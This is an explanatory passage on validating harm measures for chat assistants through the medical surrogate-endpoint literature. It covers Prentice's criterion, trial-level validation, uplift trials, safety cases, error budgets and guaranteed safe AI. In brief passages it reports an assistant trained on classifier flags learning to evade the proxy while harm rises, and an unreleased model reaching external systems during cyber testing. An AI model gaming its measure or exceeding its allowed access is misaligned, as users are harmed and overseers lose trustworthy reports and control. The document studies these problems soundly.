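| The surrogate is not part of the process that causes the outcome | Flags respond to drug names, so training removes the names and leaves the dangerous doses |
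| The treatment affects only one of several causes | Training reduces dangerous advice but leaves harmful refusals as common as before |
| The treatment works by a route that bypasses the surrogate | The assistant starts giving out a poison helpline number, so harm falls but flags do not |
| The treatment has other effects of its own | Training makes the assistant sound more confident, so users check its advice less often |

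Fleming and DeMets consider unintended effects of the treatment the most important of these. Such effects can produce a *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the heart drugs as a notable case.

The following invented trial shows how this can happen.

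| | 1,000 patients on placebo | 1,000 patients on the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with frequent extra beats | 500, of whom 50 die (10%) | 100, of whom 20 die (20%) |
| Patients with few extra beats | 500, of whom 10 die (2%) | 900, of whom 72 die (8%) |
| All deaths | 60 | 92 |

With or without the drug, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die. The drug cuts the number of such patients by 80%, yet deaths rise by about half, because the drug adds a separate risk that outweighs the benefit of fewer extra beats.

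Replacing assistant A with assistant B from the earlier comparison would produce the same paradox. B gets fewer flags than A, and for both assistants, flagged replies are far more likely to be harmful than unflagged ones. But 0.8% of B's replies are harmful, compared with 0.5% of A's.

Fleming and DeMets found similar failures in several areas of medicine.

| Treatment | Effect on the surrogate | Effect on deaths |
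|---|---|---|
| Quinidine, for an irregular heart rhythm | 50% of patients kept a normal rhythm for a year, against 25% without it | 2.9% died, against 0.8% |
| Milrinone, for heart failure | The heart pumped more blood | 29% died, against 23% on placebo |
| Diets and drugs to lower cholesterol (50 trials) | Cholesterol fell by 10% on average | Deaths rose by 1% |
| Simvastatin, a later cholesterol drug | Cholesterol fell by 25% | Deaths fell by 30% |

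In the 50 cholesterol trials, deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%. Simvastatin lowered both cholesterol and total deaths. Whether cholesterol is a good surrogate therefore depends on the method used to lower it, and the same is probably true of flags.

These examples show that a surrogate can fail even when doctors have good biological reasons to trust it. They aren't evidence of how often surrogates fail, because Fleming and DeMets chose them to illustrate failure. According to NIH's article, many drugs that lower blood pressure or cholesterol do prevent strokes, heart attacks or early deaths.

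A treatment can also affect how researchers detect the outcome. In 1996, a trial was testing whether finasteride prevented prostate cancer, using biopsies to find it. Fleming and DeMets worried that the drug would alter the blood marker that influences which men have biopsies, so the number of cancers found could change even if the number of men with cancer did not. Training can similarly lower a measure of harm by making harm harder to detect.

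### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard for surrogates. A good surrogate, on his definition, is one for which a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, give his main condition as

λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S)

Here λ is the rate at which people suffer the outcome at time t, S is their surrogate record up to that time, and Z is the treatment they received. The condition means that once we know a patient's surrogate record, knowing their treatment gives no further information about their risk. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, so λ(t | S) must differ from λ(t).

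The invented heart drug fails this condition, because patients with few extra beats have an 8% risk of death on the drug and a 2% risk on the placebo. For a chat assistant, a simpler version is

P(harm | flag, version) = P(harm | flag)

Assistants A and B nearly meet this condition for flagged replies, since 31% of A's and 29% of B's are harmful. They fail it for unflagged replies, since 0.05% of A's and 0.41% of B's are harmful. A developer who assumed that the condition held would predict from B's 530 fewer flags per million replies that B gives about 165 fewer harmful replies per million, but it gives 3,000 more.

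A developer can use the condition to diagnose a failure, but confirming that it holds is difficult. The condition requires that treatments not differ at all, and a small study may miss a real difference. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* gives this lack of statistical power as a main reason a single trial can seldom verify the condition.

A second problem is that patients with the same surrogate reading may not be comparable. Suppose a drug suppresses extra beats in patients with badly damaged hearts. Patients with few extra beats will then be sicker in the drug group than in the placebo group, where only the healthier patients have few. They may die more often for that reason alone, so a surrogate can fail the test even if the drug's whole benefit comes from suppressing the beats. Such a difference between patients can also conceal a side effect, so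 that a surrogate passes the test when it should fail. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* warns that meeting Prentice's criteria does not guarantee a causal relationship between the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a set of reporting guidelines, describes the criteria as conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice".

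In 2002, Frangakis and Rubin proposed an alternative that avoids this unfair comparison. They require that the treatment make no difference to the outcome among patients whose surrogate would be the same with or without treatment. But nobody can identify those patients from the data alone, because each patient is observed either with the treatment or without it. Counterfactual harm is hard to observe for the same reason.

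### Evidence from many trials

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by treating each trial as a single observation. In *trial-level validation*, they collect many trials that measured both the surrogate and the true outcome, and examine whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the outcome. A simple version fits a line:

effect on outcome = a + b × effect on surrogate + error

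The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in the outcome effects that the line explains. If it is 1, the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome perfectly, and if it is 0, it doesn't help predict it at all. Individual-level R² describes how closely the surrogate and the outcome are related among patients, and it can differ greatly from trial-level R². *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that a surrogate can predict survival even when changes in it don't predict changes in survival, for instance if a treatment's lethal side effects increase along with its benefits. British guidance on health technology assessment, quoted by Weir and Taylor, therefore treats patient-level association alone as insufficient.

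R² has no natural threshold for being high enough. Weir and Taylor note that Germany's institute for assessing health care uses fixed cut-offs, but they expect the right level to depend on context. They also describe a more practical figure, the *surrogate threshold effect*, which is the smallest effect on the surrogate that would justify predicting a benefit in the outcome.

For example, suppose that in past trials each percentage-point reduction in the surrogate went with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, and that 95% of new trials should come within 4 deaths per 1,000 of the prediction. A drug that lowers the surrogate by 6 points should prevent 3 deaths per 1,000, but it could plausibly cause 1 extra death per 1,000. The reduction has to exceed 8 points before every result in the 95% range is a drop in deaths.

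This method requires many earlier trials that measured the true outcome. It also depends on the next treatment resembling the previous ones. In 1996, Fleming and DeMets accepted lower blood pressure as a reliable surrogate for low-dose diuretics, which had already reduced strokes in a large trial. They did not accept it for calcium channel blockers, a newer type of drug that might have unrecognised effects.

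### Testing several versions of the assistant

A developer can apply trial-level validation to a chat assistant fairly cheaply, since training ten versions of an assistant is much easier than inventing ten drugs. The test has four steps:

1. Fix the training method, and decide how far the released assistant will go in reducing flags.
2. Save versions at several points in training, including one slightly past the planned stopping point. Repeat the training several times from different random starting points.
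3. Give each version comparable conversations, and have doctors audit random samples of the replies without knowing which version wrote them.
4. Compare each version's change in flags with its change in harmful replies.

The results might look like this for one training run. (The figures are invented, and the first and last rows match the original assistant and the milder wording.)

| Version | Flags per million replies | Harmful replies per million |
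|---|---|---|
| Original | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| A quarter of the planned training | 25,000 | 16,000 |
| Half | 20,000 | 13,000 |
| Three-quarters | 15,000 | 14,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 20,000 |

In the first three rows, the correlation between flags and harm is above 0.99, and a straight line fitted to them predicts about 5,800 harmful replies per million at the end of training, but the actual figure is 20,000. Over all five rows, the correlation is only about 0.1. A developer who tested only the first three versions would have very strong evidence for a false conclusion, so the test has to extend to the optimisation pressure planned for release. Gao and colleagues' gold scores rose before they fell, which is a reason to expect such turning points.

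The developer needs enough reference judgements to detect when harm starts to rise. With 10,000 random replies from each version, the rise from 13,000 to 20,000 would be clearly distinguishable from chance variation, but the rise from 13,000 to 14,000 would not. The developer might therefore know only roughly when the rise began, and could sensibly stop at half the planned training.

Versions from a single run are not independent evidence, because they share whatever that run happened to learn. Other runs may reach the same number of flags in a different way. For example, the assistant that asked clarifying questions and the version above both had 15,000 flags, but the assistant that asked questions gave 8,000 harmful replies and the other gave 14,000. So if the developer changes the training method, the earlier results may no longer apply, just as results for diuretics did not settle the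 question for a newer drug.

This test evaluates the classifier in its intended use, which is training the assistant. A classifier that did badly in an audit might still pass, because some errors in a measure are harmless or even help training. Doing well on the original assistant's replies doesn't guarantee a pass either, because training can push the assistant towards the few kinds of reply that the classifier misjudges.

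Doctors' judgements are also a surrogate for harm if they assess only how dangerous a reply looks. A stronger test would randomly assign users to versions of the system and check how they are a month later. If one version left 2.0% of users worse off and another 1.3%, a trial with about 7,000 users per version would have a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

### Benchmark scores and human trials

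Researchers have begun to run such trials for one type of harm, the help an AI model might give someone who wants to do damage. Developers usually assess this with benchmarks. The relevant outcome is *uplift*, or how much more a person can do with the model than with ordinary tools such as web search.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. They chose models that did well on biology benchmarks, including some on which the best models outperform experts. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to language models and the internet, and gave the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers.

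Participants attempted five tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main endpoint was completing three of them: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The researchers used a type of virus suitable for a teaching exercise.

| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
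| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

On the main endpoint, the ratio of the completion rate with the models to the rate without them is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from a three-quarters cut in success to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with the models and 18.8% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

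Other results favoured the models slightly. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). Participants with models also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The exception was final completion of the DNA task, so using progress through that task's earlier steps as a surrogate for finishing it would have wrongly predicted that participants with models would finish more often.

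Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the benchmarks and the laboratory. Benchmark questions come from experts who use technical language, whereas novices may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer, and the models frequently gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Participants may also not have used the models effectively, as 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

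The trial is good evidence that benchmark scores can overstate what novices achieve, but it provides little evidence about later systems. All of its models dated from August 2025 or earlier, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst that frontier models could enable. Novices may also get better at using the models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single study as evidence about one configuration of people, tasks and models, and keeping model versions fixed during a trial. This trial could not fully keep them fixed, because participants gained access to two new models in the final weeks.

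Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a common method for such studies. Researchers would measure people working without AI, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The main result is

U = performance with AI / performance without AI

If people cannot do the task at all without AI, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the system has created a new capability. The AI-alone condition shows whether people contribute anything or just pass on the model's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues also want studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, such as a fivefold increase. By that standard, the laboratory trial is more informative than it first appears, because its interval excludes a fivefold increase for those participants and models. But even a doubling might matter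 for a harm that could kill thousands.

Since human trials can take months, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting U for new models from their benchmark scores:

U = β₁ × benchmark 1 + β₂ × benchmark 2 + … 

Researchers would estimate each β from earlier trials and run new trials only for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a set threshold. This is trial-level validation with benchmarks as the surrogates. There is not yet enough evidence to do it well. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations on harmful tasks. Five report values of U, which range from 0.94 to 2.5, but they used different tasks and scoring methods, and only one released its data. The laboratory trial adds one more comparison, but it is between access to models and no access, so it cannot show whether a model with a lower benchmark score gives less help.

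### Harms that a trial cannot measure

Some harms are too rare to study in an ordinary trial. If an assistant's advice seriously injures one user in 100,000 and a new version doubles that rate, a trial would need about three million users of each version for a 90% chance of detecting the change. NIH's article suggests lowering the cost of medical trials by using existing databases of patients, and a developer could similarly ask users for permission to link their accounts to hospital records. Other harms take years to appear, and by then the developer may have replaced the assistant many times.

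Some harms are too grave to test in a trial. Researchers can't ethically give people an AI model to find out whether they succeed in making a biological weapon. But researchers should examine an ethical objection carefully before accepting it. The doctors who thought it unethical to withhold the heart drugs assumed that the surrogate was valid, which was what the trial needed to test.

Researchers can replace a dangerous task with a safe one that requires similar skills, as Hong and colleagues did. Vaccaco and colleagues would accept a safe task as a proxy only if uplift on it predicts uplift on other, similar tasks. Their proposed standard is lenient, and it differs between the main text, which gives an R² above 0.25 as an example, and the appendix, which recommends a correlation of at least 0.25, equivalent to an R² of only about 0.06. Whichever standard researchers choose, they can check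 it only on tasks safe enough to run, so they have to assume that the relationship also holds for the dangerous one.

Simulation lets a developer test thousands of dangerous conversations without endangering anyone. It is good at finding failures, because a simulated user who receives a lethal dose reveals a real fault in the assistant. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence that the assistant is safe, since a simulation contains only the causes of harm that its designers thought to include. If cardiologists had simulated the heart drugs in 1986, they would probably have assumed that extra beats trigger fatal rhythms and that the drugs suppress extra beats, so the simulation would have predicted fewer deaths.

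Near misses, such as dangerous advice that a user notices in time, are far more common than injuries, so a trial can measure them with fewer people. They are a good guide to injuries only if the ratio of injuries to near misses stays the same. Suppose the old assistant gives dangerous advice to 10,000 users, of whom 9,900 notice the mistake and 100 are injured. The new assistant gives it to 6,000, but sounds more confident, so 5,700 notice and 300 are injured. Near misses fall by 42% while injuries triple. Similarly, in CAST, non-fatal events were about equally common in both groups, but deaths were more than twice as common in the treated group.

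In a *natural experiment*, circumstances rather than researchers divide people into groups that can be compared. Suppose a developer releases a new version in one country three months before a similar neighbouring country. If calls to poison centres rise by 9% in the first country and 4% in the second over those months, the new version may have added about 5 percentage points to the rise. This assumes that calls would otherwise have changed by the same percentage in both countries, but a local flu outbreak or news story could easily make that false. Natural experiments measure what happens to real people, including harm that arises in ways nobody anticipated. But they provide evidence only after release, which is too late for a harm that must never happen.

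## What may be claimed after the measure has been checked

Suppose the chat assistant's developer has defined harm, audited the classifier and tested five versions saved during training. Harmful replies fell from 20,000 to 13,000 per million by the halfway point and then rose again, so the developer releases the halfway version. The classifier raises 20,000 flags per million replies from this version, compared with 30,000 for the original. The developer could word the announcement in several ways, and each needs different evidence.

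| Possible announcement | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The classifier flags a third fewer replies | The logs |
| Doctors judge fewer of the replies harmful | A blind audit of random replies from both versions |
| Fewer users end up worse off | A trial that follows users of both versions |
| This is the least harmful of the five versions | An audit precise enough to separate the best two |
| The assistant minimises harm | A limit on the measure's error for every policy that training could produce |

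In this example the last announcement is false, because the assistant that asks a clarifying question before giving risky advice produces only 8,000 harmful replies per million. The developer never trained that version in this run, so no test of the five saved versions could have revealed it.

### A safety case for the assistant

A *safety case* is a developer's argument, based on evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable for a stated use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and others later adopted them, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks.

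Evidence supports a claim only when an argument connects the two. Feakins and colleagues criticise an AI safety case that has no such argument and places evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. For the chat assistant, the evidence might be that doctors found 200 harmful replies among 10,000 from the original version and 130 among 10,000 from the new one. The developer would then have to explain why those counts apply to other conversations, for example because it chose the replies at random and the doctors did not know which version wrote them.

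A short safety case for the assistant could look like this.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The new version gives fewer harmful replies than the original |
| Definition of harm | A reply is harmful if it would probably leave the user worse off a month later than a competent professional's answer; refusals count |
| Evidence for the measure | Blind judgements by doctors on 10,000 random replies from each version, with a second doctor checking a sample |
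| Policies covered | The original and the halfway version, with no further training |
| Users covered | Adults who use the public app in English |
| Optimisation pressure tested | Training that reduced flags from 30,000 to 20,000 per million; harm rose when training went further |
| Remaining error | The reduction could be as small as 1,000 harmful replies per million |
| Events that reopen the case | More training, a new language, a serious injury, or 40 harmful replies in a monthly audit of 2,000 |

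The last row needs numbers because a vague promise to keep monitoring commits the developer to nothing. If 1.3% of replies are harmful, a monthly audit of 2,000 replies should find about 26 harmful ones, and has less than a 1% chance of finding 40 or more. If the rate returned to 2.0%, the audit would have about a 50% chance of finding 40 or more in any month, and nearly a 90% chance of doing so at least once in three months.

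Engineers in other industries maintain a safety case from the start of design until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for AI concentrate on the moment of release, when a developer argues that a system is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is only one step. Comparable decisions for the assistant include stopping training halfway and counting refusals as possible harms.

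A developer who writes the safety case after deciding to release may collect only evidence that supports the decision. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development. That answers the objection only if the evidence can change the decision. This is easier to arrange if the developer sets the conditions for reopening the case before seeing the results.

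### An error budget

Regret is at most 2e if the measure is within e of true harm for every available policy. To find e, the developer must add up every possible source of error in the measure. In the following budget, the measure is the doctors' estimate of the harm rate, and the available policies are the five saved versions. The first row follows from the size of the audit, and the other rows are invented limits that a real developer would have to justify.

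| Source of error, per million replies | Error in one version's rate | Error in the difference between two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance variation, with 10,000 replies audited per version | 3,600 | 3,500 |
| Doctors' mistakes | 1,000 | 500 |
| Refusals that people could reasonably judge either way | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Changes in what users ask after the audit | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 7,000 | 6,000 |

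With e at 7,000, the regret could be as high as 14,000. The released version's estimated harm is only 13,000, so this limit is far too loose to support "minimises harm", even if the claim covers only the five versions. To be sure of choosing the best of the five, the developer would need an e below 500, because the two best versions differ by only 1,000. Even if the doctors never made a mistake and nothing else changed, the developer would have to audit more than half a million replies per version.

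The developer can say more about the difference between two versions, because errors that affect both equally cancel out. So

true reduction ≥ measured reduction − error in the difference = 7,000 − 6,000 = 1,000

The figures for this comparison should come from a new audit of the two versions, because the lowest of several readings tends to be too low. The same cancellation would lower the limit on regret among all five versions to about 8,000, which is still more than half of the released version's estimated harm.

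The evidence therefore supports the claim that the new version reduces harm, with a best estimate of 7,000 fewer harmful replies per million and a lower limit of 1,000. This claim covers only danger to the user from single replies, because that is all the doctors assessed. They would have missed harm to other people and harm that builds up over months of use. An accurate announcement might say, "In English conversations, doctors judged fewer of the new version's replies likely to leave the user worse off."

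### Comparing the claim with the test

In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) offer policymakers a simple way to check a claim about AI, which is to compare it with what was tested. Their main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level questions on which experts with PhDs score about 65%. They find that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The claim that it can answer specialised questions across the sciences needs more evidence, and the claim that it has general graduate-level reasoning is largely unsupported.

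Salaudeen and colleagues focus on capabilities but say their method also works for claims about risk. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a similar approach to grade safety studies as reasonable, to be read with caution, or insufficient. The top grade requires researchers to define what they are measuring, distinguish it from similar things and address other explanations for the results. Even this grade supports only "moderate confidence" in the findings.

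In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its safety and security practices "align with emerging legal requirements", including a Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This claim is about practices, so the right evidence for it is a comparison of those practices with the legal texts. Even perfect agreement with the law would not show that any model does little harm, and OpenAI does not claim there that it would.

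According to the framework, OpenAI applies its processes for assessing and reducing systemic risk to covered models that it has deployed externally, "and in some cases internally" for risks that arise when models circumvent oversight. The framework is therefore not evidence that OpenAI assesses every internal model in this way. This limit matters in practice, because an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI tightened its controls, paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began to rewrite its safety rules. The incident does not contradict the framework's limited claim about coverage, but an event of this sort should reopen a safety case.

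Thorough documentation can create a similar misunderstanding. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard way to present evaluation results, includes a score for how complete the reporting is. The paper warns that developers may treat a high score as evidence that the evaluation was good, when the score measures only how completely they reported it.

Researchers' claims about their own measures deserve the same examination. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) tested an automated judge that rates how concerning a chatbot's replies are. The judge separated curated high-risk and low-risk conversations almost perfectly. On 488 ratings by 27 clinicians, the judge's ratings correlated with a clinician's at 0.49, while two clinicians' ratings of the same reply correlated at 0.41. The paper concludes that the automated ratings were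 at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgement.

The test supports that conclusion if "reliable" means agreement with another clinician. But the comparison favours any judge that is more consistent than a person. If the clinicians' disagreements are random, a judge that captured their shared view perfectly would correlate with one clinician at √0.41 = 0.64. The judge's estimated correlation with the shared view is therefore 0.49 / 0.64, or about 0.77. This is good evidence that the judge follows clinical opinion fairly well. To show that it measures harm to patients, researchers would need to follow the patients.

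*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found that about three-quarters of the papers it reviewed, in both AI ethics and AI safety, shared the theme that safety claims must be supported by evidence.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want much stronger guarantees than audits and trials can provide. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes systems with a mathematical limit on the probability of unacceptable outcomes. It compares current AI testing to early bridge-building. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. However, engineers could see when a bridge had collapsed, so they did not have to validate a measure of collapse first.

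The proposal has three parts, and the measure of harm affects two of them.

| Part | What it does | Where harm comes in |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the system's outputs affect the world | It must predict the facts that harm depends on, such as whether a user will take the suggested dose |
| Safety specification | States mathematically which effects are acceptable | It contains a definition of harm or a proxy for it |
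| Verifier | Proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or limits the probability that it does not | It takes the other two parts as given |

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, so a sound specification would need a very detailed world model. Requiring the chatbot never to give advice that it "believes" to be harmful would avoid some of this difficulty, but nobody has a reliable way to extract a neural network's beliefs. They also concede that harm has no sharp boundary and that proxies for it can fail once a system optimises them.

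This leads to the main objection. A proof that a system meets its specification gives no information about whether the specification captures harm. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* makes the same criticism when it points out that the guarantees depend on the chosen specification and world model. The possible errors add up as follows:

probability of harm ≤ v + w + s

Here v is the verifier's limit on the probability of breaking the specification, w is the probability that the world model is wrong in a way that matters, and s is the probability that a reply meets the specification but does harm anyway.

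For example, suppose the specification forbids any reply that the classifier would flag, and the verifier proves that the assistant breaks it at most once in a million replies. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a world model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a proof covering n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.0001 and ten steps, w is 0.1%. But in every million replies from the assistant with the milder wording, the classifier misses 19,800 harmful ones, so s is 1.98%. The total is about 2.08%, and proving that the assistant never breaks the specification would reduce it by only 0.0001 percentage points.

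Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty is not peculiar to theirs. They are right, so a developer who trains on flags cannot use the objection to defend flags, but the reply does not make s any smaller. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI systems to help by criticising proposed specifications and finding cases in which two candidates disagree. A refusal to tell a worried parent about an overdose would be such a case if only one specification counted refusals as harm. Someone would still have to judge which specification was right, and the comparison would miss any case that both get wrong in the same way.

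Another option is a cautious specification, which forbids some harmless behaviour along with the harmful. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* explains the equivalent idea for world models: a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without being precise. A chat assistant's specification could forbid every reply that states a drug dose. A proof that the assistant meets this specification would establish that it never states a wrong dose. However, the assistant would also refuse the worried parent, so the specification is cautious about dangerous advice but not about harm as a whole.

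Critics doubt that the method can cover subtler harms. One comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would write a specification that an AI system will not exploit human psychology. Another calls the idea of specifying and verifying non-trivial safety properties "risible", though it supports monitoring systems while they run. Martinez Suñe points out that a specification can limit the probability of harmful outcomes without requiring a failure rate of zero, so some critics are wrong to assume that the programme promises certainty.

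The method is most convincing where people can state the forbidden outcome exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make pathogens on a specified list. The list might omit a dangerous pathogen, but the claim that the machine cannot make anything on the list would still be true and useful.

### What the impossibility arguments rule out

Young argues from information theory that nobody can completely specify harm for a system if harm is defined outside its specification. The uncertainty about harm O that remains once someone knows the specification S is

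H(O | S) = H(O) − I(O; S)

where H(O) is the uncertainty beforehand and I(O; S) is the information that the specification provides. A specification is complete only if the remaining uncertainty is zero.

If "outside" means only that people define harm independently of the specification, the conclusion does not follow, because a specification can match an external fact exactly. For example, a rule against exceeding a drug's legal maximum dose can state that dose. If "outside" means that the specification always leaves out something relevant to harm, the conclusion follows, but it is very close to the assumption. That assumption is plausible for harm in general, because so many circumstances affect whether someone ends up worse off.

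An incomplete specification can still support a limited claim. Suppose a written definition settles 95% of cases and leaves 5% open. If half of the open cases are harmful and nothing indicates which, the remaining uncertainty averages 0.05 bits per case, so the specification is incomplete. But the developer can calculate the harm rate twice, as with ambiguous refusals, counting every open case first as harmful and then as harmless. The true rate must lie between the two results, which differ by at most 5 percentage points. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety they would provide, and the highest level covers everything people might want in every context. Young's argument counts against that level but does not rule out the lower ones, which include rules for limited safety properties.

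*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* adds results from computer science. No procedure can decide, for every sufficiently general program, whether it has a given non-trivial property. No procedure can decide, for every sufficiently expressive system, whether its next action will cause harm either. The paper also cites Agarwal, who shows that a finite number of observations cannot generally certify a system for an unlimited range of inputs. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports that when a system checks the meaning of its own behaviour, even simplified versions of the problem are NP-complete.

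These results are about the worst case, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* acknowledges, and they do not imply that every system is hard to check. No procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop, but anyone can see that a program that prints one word and ends will stop. The developer's claim is also about how often harm occurs, not about the worst case. If doctors read 30,000 randomly chosen replies and find none harmful, the harm rate in such conversations is probably below one in 10,000, even if some message that nobody has ever sent would produce a lethal answer. This limit would no longer hold if hostile users began to search for such messages, so the safety case has to state which users it covers.

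As the paper points out, even a rate as low as one in 10,000 allows up to 100 harmful replies a month if there are a million conversations. A developer should therefore report the expected number of harmful replies as well as the rate.

It also argues that making each system safe does not make society safe, because systems interact with one another and with institutions. In its example from predictive policing, sending more officers to an area leads them to record more crime there, which leads the program to send still more officers. This can happen even if the officers record crime accurately wherever they go. Similarly, if enough people used a chat assistant in place of a pharmacist, some pharmacies might close, and an audit of single replies would not detect the loss. This is a reason to limit the claim to the harms that the developer measured, but it does not refute a claim limited in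 that way.

### The cost of checking first

A critic could object that this checking would keep useful systems from the public. Every measure of harm is imperfect, and people suffer avoidable harm while a developer improves one. If the assistant's new version really prevents 7,000 harmful replies a month, a three-month delay allows 21,000 more of them.

The objection is strong when mistakes are easy to reverse. Suppose the new version either prevents 7,000 harmful replies a month or causes 3,000 more, as assistant B did compared with A. Releasing it immediately does less harm on average than waiting, unless the chance of the bad result exceeds 70%. If the bad result were equivalent to 700,000 harmful replies, a 1% chance of it would justify waiting. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want developers to bear the burden of proof above certain levels of risk.

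But the objection concerns when to release a system, whereas validation is a condition for claiming that the system reduces harm. The developer can release the new version, report that flags have fallen by a third, and say that it has not yet measured harm. Salaudeen and colleagues similarly recommend that before deployment in critical areas, developers state what their evaluations are meant to show and why the evidence is valid. They say the recommendation is not meant to slow AI development. It could still delay some releases, since collecting the evidence takes time, but a developer can also meet the requirement by claiming less.

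Some checks are also inexpensive. Doctors who read only 200 unflagged replies from the assistant with the milder wording would almost certainly find that the classifier was missing harm. Larger studies cost more, and Dalrymple and colleagues worry that developers who must repeat expensive tests for every new system will cut corners. They expect formal specifications and verification tools to cost less per system as developers reuse them. Developers can also reuse a written definition of harm and a trained panel of doctors, but they still need a new sample of replies for each new version.
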